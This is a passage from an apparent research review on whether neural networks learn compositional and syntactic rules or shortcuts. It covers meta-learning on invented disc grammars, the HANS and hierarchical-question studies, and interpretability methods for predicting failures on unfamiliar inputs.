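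To test how a language model handles new combinations, a researcher can invent a word, show it to the model in one kind of sentence and test the model on it in others. Separate scores for each kind of sentence are more useful than an average, and repeating the test in a second answer format would show how much the results depend on notation. Measuring the network's internal states may also help, as An and Du (2026) found for small transformers in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. However, using an invented word ensures only that the word is new, not the sentence structure. To test a new structure, researchers have to know which structures the training text lacked, and outsiders seldom do.

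## Whether practice on many small grammars teaches rules

More varied sentences helped networks use familiar phrases in new positions, but in those experiments each network learned a single grammar. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained one network on 100,000 small grammars. Words change meaning from one grammar to the next, so the network has to work out each grammar from a few examples instead of relying on remembered meanings. They called this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and presented it as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. They also published the trained networks, and two groups that tested them on new questions reported in 2026 that the challenge still stands.

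### A language of coloured discs

Each exercise, called an episode, gives the learner 14 phrases in an invented language with their translations into rows of coloured discs, then 10 more phrases to translate. In one version of the episode that Lake and Baroni also gave to people, "dax" means yellow, "fep" red, "blicket" pink and "gazzer" green. Three other words change how the words around them are translated, and the learner has to infer how.

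| Word | Example | Translation | What the word does |
|---|---|---|---|
| wif | blicket wif | pink pink pink | Repeats the disc before it three times |
| zup | fep zup dax | red yellow red | Puts the first disc on both sides of the second |
| kiki | dax kiki blicket | pink yellow | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after |

Longer examples show which word applies first. "Fep kiki dax zup blicket" means yellow pink yellow red, so zup acts on its two neighbours before kiki swaps the order of the results.

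"Gazzer" appears in the examples only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN. One test phrase is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer zup fep" gives green red green, "dax wif" gives three yellows, and "kiki" puts the yellows first. The answer has six discs, while the longest translation in the examples has four.

### Training and the comparison with people

The network is a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A program generated the training grammars at random, each with four colour words and three function words like those in the table. The network reads the examples and the test phrase together as one text. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it has to work out the new grammar from that text. Lake and Baroni kept the grammar from the human experiment out of training, along with versions that used other words and colours.

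The 25 people in the experiment got 80.7% of the test phrases right, and 72.5% of the phrases whose answers were longer than any in the examples. The best network from ten training runs got every phrase right when it gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni report in their supplement that the average run scored 92.9%. A transformer trained in the ordinary way on just the 14 examples got none of the test phrases right.

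When the researchers drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, the network scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. It also made some human-like mistakes, such as translating every word as one disc, even "wif". But Lake and Baroni had trained it to make such mistakes by using answers that imitated human errors as the targets for about a fifth of the training phrases.

MLC also helped on the older benchmarks. A version that swapped word meanings between episodes cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.3% to 0.2%, and on the lexical tests in COGS from 6.1% to 0.9%. The network still got everything wrong on the structural tests in COGS and on long SCAN commands, because the swaps had given it practice with words in new roles but not with new sentence structures.

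The best evidence that the network learns rules comes from tests on 26 function rules that never occurred in training. Each rule produced a row of eight discs, for example by turning two colours A and B into BBBABBBA. The three best networks inferred these rules from examples and applied them correctly more than 99% of the time.

### How a network could follow a rule it has never seen

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced the mechanism in a smaller transformer that had learned a similar task and got 98% of 2,000 held-out episodes right. Suppose an example shows that "fep zup dax" is red yellow red, and the question is "gazzer zup blicket". Some attention heads link each colour in the example to the position of its word, which gives the pattern first, third, first. Other heads link green to the first position in the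 question and pink to the third. The network then arranges the colours in that pattern and answers green pink green.

The researchers tested this account by swapping the position information of two words in the question. As they had predicted, the head that selects the output moved its attention from one colour to the other, but they did not show that the whole answer changed with it.

This procedure would explain how a network can apply an unfamiliar rule such as BBBABBBA. The network copies the order of the example and fills in new colours, which works for any colours and any order. But this explanation covers only one function word applied to single words. In a phrase with several function words, the network must also decide which acts first and pass its result to the next, and copying one example's order does not do that. Tang and colleagues also studied a different network from Lake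 and Baroni's, and the two may work differently.

### Small changes to the test phrases

Lake and Baroni used ten test phrases to compare networks with people. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same grammar and examples but generated 100 other phrases. They tested the network Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. For the other 24, the result depended on which word meant which colour.

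The network could translate "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which was in the original test, but when "dax" replaced the first "gazzer", it gave the intended answer in only 46% of assignments. Accepting a second way of grouping the words would raise the score to 70%. Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the examples might have caused the failure, so Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them. The two scores rose to 64% and 86%, so the order did account for part of the failure. But the order of the examples doesn't affect what the phrase means, so a learner that had inferred the grammar would not have needed them to be shuffled.

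The network's accuracy also depended on the colour. With the examples in their fixed order, it got this phrase right 62% of the time when the word it had seen only by itself meant green, and 16% of the time when that word meant yellow. A general algorithm would do equally well with either colour, so the network has at best an imperfect version of one.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule for "wif" from repeating a disc three times to repeating it a different number of times. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs when applied to a single word. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or to repeat it once, which means leaving it unchanged. They also trained new networks without any rule of length four, and these could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although they had practised shorter and longer rules.

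That result is compatible with the success on 26 new rules, because those rules all had length eight, which the network had practised. Together, the two experiments suggest that MLC teaches a network to follow new arrangements of a familiar length, but not to infer a missing length from neighbouring ones, which a person presumably would do.

### Three levels of evidence

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned rules. Benchmark evidence, the weakest, is a high score on a standard test. Behavioural evidence comes from varying the length, form and combination of the rules and checking whether the network still applies what the examples demonstrate. Grammar-level evidence requires researchers to recover an explicit grammar from the network's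 internal computations and show that it accounts for the network's answers. Willkomm and colleagues collected the first two kinds, and they point out that behavioural tests can expose a failure to apply rules but can't prove that the network has learned them.

#### The benchmark

Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the transformer, which scored 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's 200 validation grammars. No training grammar matched any of these exactly. But when the researchers compared the grammars without regard to which word stood for which colour or rule, they found that 178 of the 200 used a combination of three rule forms that had occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and one contained an unfamiliar form. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the network can attach new words to familiar sets of rules. This criticism does not apply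 to the grammar in the human experiment, because Lake and Baroni excluded it from training, along with every version that only renamed its words.

Easy phrases also raise the average. The transformer got over 99% of phrases right when they had no function word, but 74.0% of phrases right when the last rule to apply joined two stretches of any length, as kiki does. In an earlier analysis of the published network, Woydt and colleagues found a validation episode on which it scored only 41%. The word for "twice" appeared in only one example in that episode, next to the word for "thrice", and the network kept confusing the two.

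#### Longer phrases and unfamiliar rules

In training, no phrase had more than eight words and no answer more than eight discs. Within those limits, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word ones. It also fell when the researchers changed only the length of the phrase and kept the grammar and examples the same. On seven-word phrases that used a rule for swapping two stretches of words, the transformer got 74% to 78% right when one stretch was a single word and 36% to 51% right when both were longer, although the rule was the same. But 69.3% of training phrases had only two to four words, so accuracy was higher where the transformer had more practice.

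With one word more than the limit, accuracy fell to 16.3%, even when the answer had no more than eight discs. When the right answer was longer, the network nearly always stopped after the eighth disc. This explains why it could not repeat a disc nine times, but not why it failed on rules that should return a single disc. On those rules, the networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested mostly returned two discs, and every training rule for single words had returned at least two.

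They also compared two kinds of new rule. The first kind paired a familiar arrangement of words with a familiar pattern of seven discs, in a combination that had not appeared in training. Accuracy on these rules was 95%, against 96% for pairings from training. The second kind broke a convention that all the training grammars shared, for example by putting the function word first, taking three colour words instead of two, or ignoring one of its words. Accuracy on these was between 13% and 45%. The examples showed the unconventional rules as often as the conventional ones, so a lack of evidence does not explain the difference.

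#### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Their most revealing test stays inside the limits and uses two ordinary rules. Let *f* swap what comes before and after it, as kiki does, and let *g* join the two in their original order. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be colour words, and A, B, C and D their discs. In a grammar where *g* acts before *f*, the phrase "*a f b g c f d*" can be worked out like this:

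1. "*b g c*" gives B C.
2. Swapping that with *d* gives D B C.
3. Swapping *a* with the result gives D B C A.

The transformer got none of these phrases right. About 80% of its answers would have been right if *g* had been another *f*, which here would give D C B A. Yet when the researchers asked for the inner expression by itself, and separately for the outer step with the inner result filled in, it got both right 98.8% of the time. It also got every phrase with three *f*s right, and those are just as long. It could reproduce all the examples, which included *f* and *g* together in both orders.

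The network that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers failed in the same way, so imitating human mistakes did not cause the failure. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that MLC teaches recombination, not rules. That may be too simple, because filling new colours into a demonstrated pattern already follows a limited rule. But the network cannot reliably use the result of one rule as the input to another.

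### What counts in the network's defence

Lake and Baroni had anticipated some of these failures. They wrote that MLC should succeed when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. Their claim does not cover nine-word phrases, rules that return a single disc, or function words in new positions.

The drop in accuracy between two and eight words, the effect of colour and the failure to combine *f* with *g* all occurred within the training distribution. A defender could answer that long phrases with mixed rules were possible but rare in training, since 76.5% of training phrases had at most one function word. But then "within the training distribution" would have to mean "common in training", and a user would need to know how often each kind of phrase had occurred before trusting an answer.

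People don't follow rules perfectly either. The participants got almost a fifth of the phrases wrong, and Griffiths and colleagues argue that a network trained to behave symbolically may describe human thinking more precisely than a purely symbolic model. Neither 2026 study gave its new tests to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network does. That is easy to believe for "repeat once", but people might well get long phrases wrong. Sharing human errors makes the network more useful to a psychologist, but it helps someone who has to rely on the network's answers only if they already know which errors people make.

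Irie and Lake (2024) offer a broader defence in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, arguing that networks have often failed at systematic generalisation because ordinary training neither rewarded it nor let them practise it. Similar training has worked in other domains. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network handled combinations of colours and animals that were not in its examples. Like people, it learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

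*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends MLC to spatial reasoning puzzles, where success again depended on practice with combinations. Willkomm and colleagues report that removing two-step combinations from training reduced accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%. Irie and Lake themselves expect a network that has practised one kind of multi-step problem to fail on very different kinds, and they do not resolve how to train a skill that transfers to them.

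### Whether large language models escape the limit

Ordinary text may give language models similar practice. Irie and Lake point out that a passage often introduces a new concept and then uses it in new combinations, so a model can better predict the next word if it picks up the concept from the passage. Trillions of words provide far more varied practice than 100,000 grammars of coloured discs.

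In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the disc task to GPT-4, which got 58% right when the examples were ordered from shortest to longest and 14% when they were in random order. GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is still worth testing newer models for sensitivity to order, since the small network showed it too.

Willkomm and colleagues suspect that large models have a similar limit, which the size and variety of their training data hide. Their experiments do not test this, and large models may not share the failure with *f* and *g*. The disc network had to start its answer without writing down any intermediate result. A language model can write D B C first, which leaves only the outer step, and even the disc network could do that step. The model would still have to work out which part to do first.

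Willkomm and colleagues propose retraining the small network on a wider range of grammars to see whether the failure disappears or just moves to other inputs. For example, researchers could include mixed chains of three function words in training, raise the limits on length, and then test chains of four, five and six. If accuracy collapsed at four, the network would have learned just one more pattern from its training. If accuracy held up at six, the network would be more likely to have learned to apply one rule to the result of another.

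Researchers can study the same question in a large model without retraining it. They would invent a grammar and ask for the inner part, the outer step and the whole phrase in separate prompts, then repeat this with the colours reassigned and the examples shuffled. A model that applies the rules should get the whole phrase right about as often as it gets both parts right, whereas the disc network scored 0% on the whole phrase and 98.8% on both parts. Running the test with and without written steps would show whether users need to ask for the steps, and giving the test to people would supply the missing human comparison. Repeating and reversing are common operations in computer code, so the grammar should also contain rules that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data, such as BBBABBBA.

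## Whether models learn syntactic rules or shortcuts that fit the same sentences

Two rules of grammar, like "plus" and "quus", can agree on every training example and differ on a new sentence. English questions are a well-studied case. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" This question fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary wherever it appears. To use the hierarchical rule, a learner has to know which words belong to which clause.

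The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause that describes the unicorn. The hierarchical rule skips it and moves "does", which gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves "doesn't" and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Verb endings raise the same problem. In the present tense, "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", because the verb agrees with the subject, "zebra". A learner who makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "peacocks", says "smile" instead. If the two nouns in each training sentence are always both singular or both plural, the two rules give the same verb, so the learner can't tell from those sentences which rule is right.

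To find out whether a network has learned the hierarchical rule or the linear rule, researchers train it only on sentences where both rules give the same answer, then test it on sentences where they give different answers. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule and one that always follows the linear rule both score 100% on a standard test, but on these sentences the first scores 100% and the second 0%.

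### Shortcuts in ordinary training data

Ordinary training data can also fit both syntactic rules and shortcuts. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs for judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI were using three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Where it fails |
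|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any other sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies every complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

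The training set favored these shortcuts. It had 2,158 examples that supported the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could label those examples correctly by learning another shortcut for words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. The four models they tested, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, all did well on the standard MNLI test. But on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

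Other researchers had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT therefore probably had the grammatical information but did not use it for this task. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe, which also suggests that the training data largely caused them. These older results don't describe current models.

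### One hundred copies of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting parameters of the small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, and from 0% to 66% on the swaps of subject and object. Since guessing gives 50%, even the best copies had not clearly learned to tell who did what to whom, but some relied on the shortcut much less than others.

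*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a later analysis of these copies.

According to this 2023 paper, grouping the copies by their HANS results gives almost the same two groups as grouping them by their parameters after training. Within a group, one copy's parameters can be changed gradually into another's without the loss rising much, but moving between groups means passing through settings with high loss. This suggests that training produced two distinct solutions, and that the copies that did worse on HANS were not simply less well trained.

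### When networks come to prefer the hierarchical rule

Earlier studies had found that transformers nearly always follow the linear rule, scoring below 20% on separating sentences. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained similar networks for much longer. Average accuracy on those sentences reached 80%, and several networks were nearly perfect. As in grokking, the improvement came long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off, the point where the earlier studies had stopped training.

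Some networks did not learn the hierarchical rule even after long training. Murty and colleagues tested networks with two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth learned the rule most often. They also measured how closely each network's computation resembled one that combines words into phrases and phrases into clauses. Even the networks that failed to learn the rule learned to group words roughly correctly, so a network can represent much of a sentence's structure and still apply the wrong rule.

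The training data matter too. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Training could not include the question form of such sentences, because that would reveal the rule. But the networks also had to copy statements unchanged, and those statements could include centre-embedded ones.

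The researchers trained 50 networks on each kind of data, varying only the random seed. None of the networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions without centre-embedded statements to copy, but networks strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. To predict the words of such a statement, a network has to link "unicorn" to "does" across the clause in between, although copying the statement never shows it how to form the question. The networks apparently applied what they learned from copying to questions.

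Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome hard to predict. Qin and colleagues tested each network on separating sentences every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability as the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

*TV = (1/T) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|*

Here *T* is the number of tests and *Accₜ* is the accuracy at test *t*. A network whose accuracy keeps swinging between 20% and 80% has an instability of 0.6, and one that stays at 0% or 100% has an instability of 0. Nearly all the stable networks ended close to 0% or 100%. When 10% of the copied statements were not centre-embedded, some seeds settled on the hierarchical rule, some settled on the linear rule, and others kept swinging. All of them scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence.

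The variety of sentence structures also affected what networks learned. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, networks were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the general rule. These networks had a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the thresholds probably don't apply to language models. But the results fit the evidence from COGS that varied phrases help networks generalise.

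### Attention patterns that reveal the rule

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, found that attention patterns can reveal which rule a small transformer will follow on new inputs. The full study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), covers 270 networks that learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses.

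Two rules fit the training strings. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", which has two closing parentheses after its first opening one. The researchers excluded from training every string that the two rules classify differently.

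Every network scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On strings where the counting rule and the nesting rule give different answers, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, three always followed the nesting rule, and the rest followed each rule on some strings.

Li and colleagues then looked at the attention heads while the networks processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the separating strings. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most of those strings had no such head.

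The method also worked for English questions. The researchers checked 79 networks for an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of the networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on sentences that distinguish it from the shortcut. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

An attention head can be a sign that a network follows a rule without helping the network apply it. When the researchers made all heads attend equally to every earlier symbol, networks with one type of parenthesis-tracking head got worse at rejecting the separating strings, but networks with another type got better. The second type had therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though its presence was a good sign that a network would follow it. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings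 by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on those strings would have revealed little about the heads' role on new ones.

These predictions depended on knowing the two main candidate rules in advance and being able to compare hundreds of networks that had learned the same task. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large language model to compare in this way.

### How language models make verbs agree

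Language models train on text with many sentences where a syntactic rule and a linear rule predict different words, so a purely linear rule would often lead them to predict the wrong word. The question for these models is whether they use one mechanism for many constructions or a separate mechanism for each.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports which units in seven models responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb ("the dogs bark") or between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), relied on overlapping sets of units. This was also true in Russian and Chinese. The overlap is evidence of a common resource, but the shared units could still take part in different computations.

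*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traced those computations in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations with a few features from a long list. Pythia-70M marks plural nouns with features shared across every type of sentence tested, and mostly treats singular as the default. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B do much the same.

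If the verb comes directly after its subject, Pythia-70M doesn't need attention to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. But in "The men in the park are", attention has to carry the information that "men" is plural to "park", the last word before the verb. One circuit carries it there directly, and another carries it through "in", the word after the subject.

The second circuit causes errors in sentences that begin "The lawyers that the minister". The next verb should be singular because its subject is "minister". But the circuit spreads a plural signal from "lawyers" across the whole clause, including "minister", and this signal competes with the correct singular one. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural signal just before the verb, the model's preference for a singular verb increased.

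*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that errors on complicated sentences may show that models use specific patterns instead of a general agreement rule. The Pythia-70M result partly supports this, because the model has different circuits for different sentences. But the model has the right information, so the error is partly due to interference, like GPT-2 XL's failures to close parentheses. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the full circuits only in the smallest model, so larger models may not have this interference.

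Networks trained identically can learn to pass information between subject and verb by different routes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained two-layer networks on simple agreement sentences. In three runs, cutting one attention link between the subject and the verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. In a fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, so the network failed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

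### One mechanism for many kinds of gap

In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" even though it comes first. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. The same relation occurs in "the hat that she bought" and "It was the hat that she bought", and many linguists think these constructions share one underlying structure.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat them alike. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Using distributed alignment search, the researchers looked for a single direction *a* in the activations that carries this difference. They then changed the activations *b* of a sentence without a filler to match those of a sentence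 with one, *s*, along that direction only:

*b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a*

If the model then expects the sentence to end, the direction carries information about the filler. The direction was learned from six constructions and tested on a seventh, where it worked significantly better than on two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. The results were similar in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

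The transfer was weaker between sentences about people ("who") and things ("what"), although this difference doesn't affect the grammar. A direction learned from sentences with one clause also lost much of its effect partway through sentences with two, as in "I know who the woman said that the man liked", and recovered only near the gap. Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned on common ones.

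Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that distributed alignment search did badly on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, whereas activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results. Some of the difference between "who" and "what" may therefore come from the search method rather than the model.

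Their patching experiments still support a shared mechanism. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads mattered in all seven filler-gap constructions. Multiplying the heads' output by up to 1.5 improved or maintained accuracy on a separate grammar test, including on kinds of gap the researchers had not used to find the heads. This scaling also helped with agreement across intervening phrases and with HANS, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally.

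Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism for handling "any" and "ever" across the contexts that allow these words. "No student has ever left" is fine, for example, but "The student has ever left" is not. Different model components mattered in the eight kinds of context they studied, which included negation, questions and conditionals. How a model handles "ever" after "no" is therefore a poor guide to how it handles "ever" after "if".

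A shared mechanism may also take a lot of data to learn. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears by age 12. They found signs of a mechanism common to questions and sentences like "This robot, the student made", but its strength varied with the words and the construction. The model also needed far more text than children, who show sensitivity to the gap left when a phrase moves to the front of a sentence at around 18 months.

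### Finding the cases that separate the rules

The standard scores of the 100 copies of BERT differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and a developer could not have told from them which copies relied most on the shortcut. To predict what a network will do on inputs where the rules give different answers, a developer has to test it on such inputs.

Designing such a test requires guessing which rules the network might have learned, and the guess may miss some. In the parenthesis study, the individual answers of 18 one-layer networks showed that they followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule on the separating strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected those that began with a closing one. About 55% of the strings began with a closing parenthesis, so the networks rejected about 55% of them, a rate that looks like guessing between counting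 and nesting. The networks did not use this third rule on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers, so no test on those strings would have exposed it.

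## Whether looking inside predicts behaviour on new inputs better than testing does

Attention patterns helped predict which small networks would reject unfamiliar strings of parentheses, but anyone who had those strings could have tested the networks on them. Looking inside a network is slow and usually gives an incomplete account, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something that tests don't.

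### The case for relying on tests

People rely on many things they can't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Until then, doctors prescribed it because it had worked for earlier patients. By the same reasoning, a neural network that does well on a wide range of tests deserves trust, whatever happens inside it.

Tests also put a number on the risk. If a model fails on a share *p* of all questions, the chance that it answers *n* randomly chosen ones without a mistake is

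*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that it answers all of 3,000 randomly drawn inputs correctly is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such inputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The calculation is the same for a model of any size.

Accounts of mechanisms are harder to scale. The researchers who found the 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition still could not explain how the model maps days of the week to numbers. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that studying individual circuits often does little to predict failures in real use. It proposes measuring properties of the whole network that are associated with later failure, as doctors use biomarkers to assess disease risk.

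But the tester's calculation assumes that future questions come from the same pool as the test questions. A perfect record on sums up to 100 gives no such guarantee for 60 + 41. To rely on the record for a new case, the tester needs a reason to think that it resembles the old ones. With aspirin, the reason was that human bodies work in much the same way, but there were exceptions. In the early 1980s, studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Vane's explanation had not predicted this either, so knowing one mechanism does not rule out surprises.

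Testers should include unusual inputs, but they can include only the kinds they think of. Researchers can measure whether information from inside a network predicts its failures on changed inputs better than the best forecast from its outputs, and that comparison is what matters in practice.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is running

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks for which earlier work had identified at least part of the mechanism. For each task, they used distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to locate a key variable in the model's activations. They then changed the prompts in two ways without changing the task.

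| Task | Key variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | Whether the answer is the first or second name | Chinese names; a rephrased prompt |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Whether it is above the lower limit and below the upper one | Another currency symbol; typing errors |
| Name a city's country | The country | A prompt in Japanese; unusual worked examples |
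| Answer a multiple-choice question | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a misleading fifth option |
| Follow an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased request |

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the key variable. Suppose a new sentence says that Mei and Lan were working at a school and Lan decided to give a book to someone, and the model answers "Mei", the first name. The researchers take the part of the model's state that should encode "first" and insert it while the model processes a familiar sentence in which John gives something to Mary. If the state really encodes "first", the model should now answer "John" instead of "Mary". They repeat this with *k* familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly, and the score is the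 share of swaps that work:

*score = (number of swaps that give the predicted answer) / k*

A low score suggests that "Mei" came from some other process, so the answer is suspect. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. But if the model clearly encodes "second" and wrongly answers "Lan", the swaps will also agree with that answer, so the method is better at detecting unclear internal states than mistakes that the model encodes clearly.

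The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier on the part of the state that holds the variable, using familiar sentences, to distinguish "first" from "second". On a new sentence, they use the classifier's probability for the most likely value as their prediction. This probability should be low if the state lies between the two values or is unlike either.

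Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Correctness probes are classifiers trained on the activations from right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt, without regard to what those activations do. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

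On familiar prompts, looking for the mechanism had no consistent advantage. In the price task, a probe at the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. When the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and it scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. The table shows seven of the changes, with the best of four confidence scores for each.

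| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prompt in Japanese | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Unusual worked examples | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Rephrased Harry Potter request | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

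The country task shows the difference most clearly. Each prompt began with two worked examples of cities and their countries. When both cities were in Vietnam, the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation did equally well, at about 0.93. When both were in Suriname, the model made more mistakes and the confidence score did worse, at 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

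Value probing was erratic. It scored 0.870 on prices with typing errors but 0.611 on Chinese names, well below the model's own confidence.

These results support the claim that mechanisms help predict behaviour, though some margins are small. For the Japanese prompt and the rephrased Harry Potter request, their lead over confidence is within the variation between runs. Confidence was clearly the better predictor on longer passages. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, so the results don't show how often the method would raise false alarms after a harmless change.

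False alarms matter because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a useful model is mostly right. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers with 40 mistakes, it would flag 32 mistakes and 192 correct answers, so only one flag in seven would mark a mistake.

The study also found that the better the swaps worked on familiar prompts, the better the method generally predicted mistakes. But some states in early layers passed nearly every swap and still predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

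### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Counterfactual simulation is used to assess one answer at a time, but a developer may first need to choose a model that will cope with a change in its inputs. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 48 image classifiers by how well they would handle an unfamiliar visual style. They trained the classifiers on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth.

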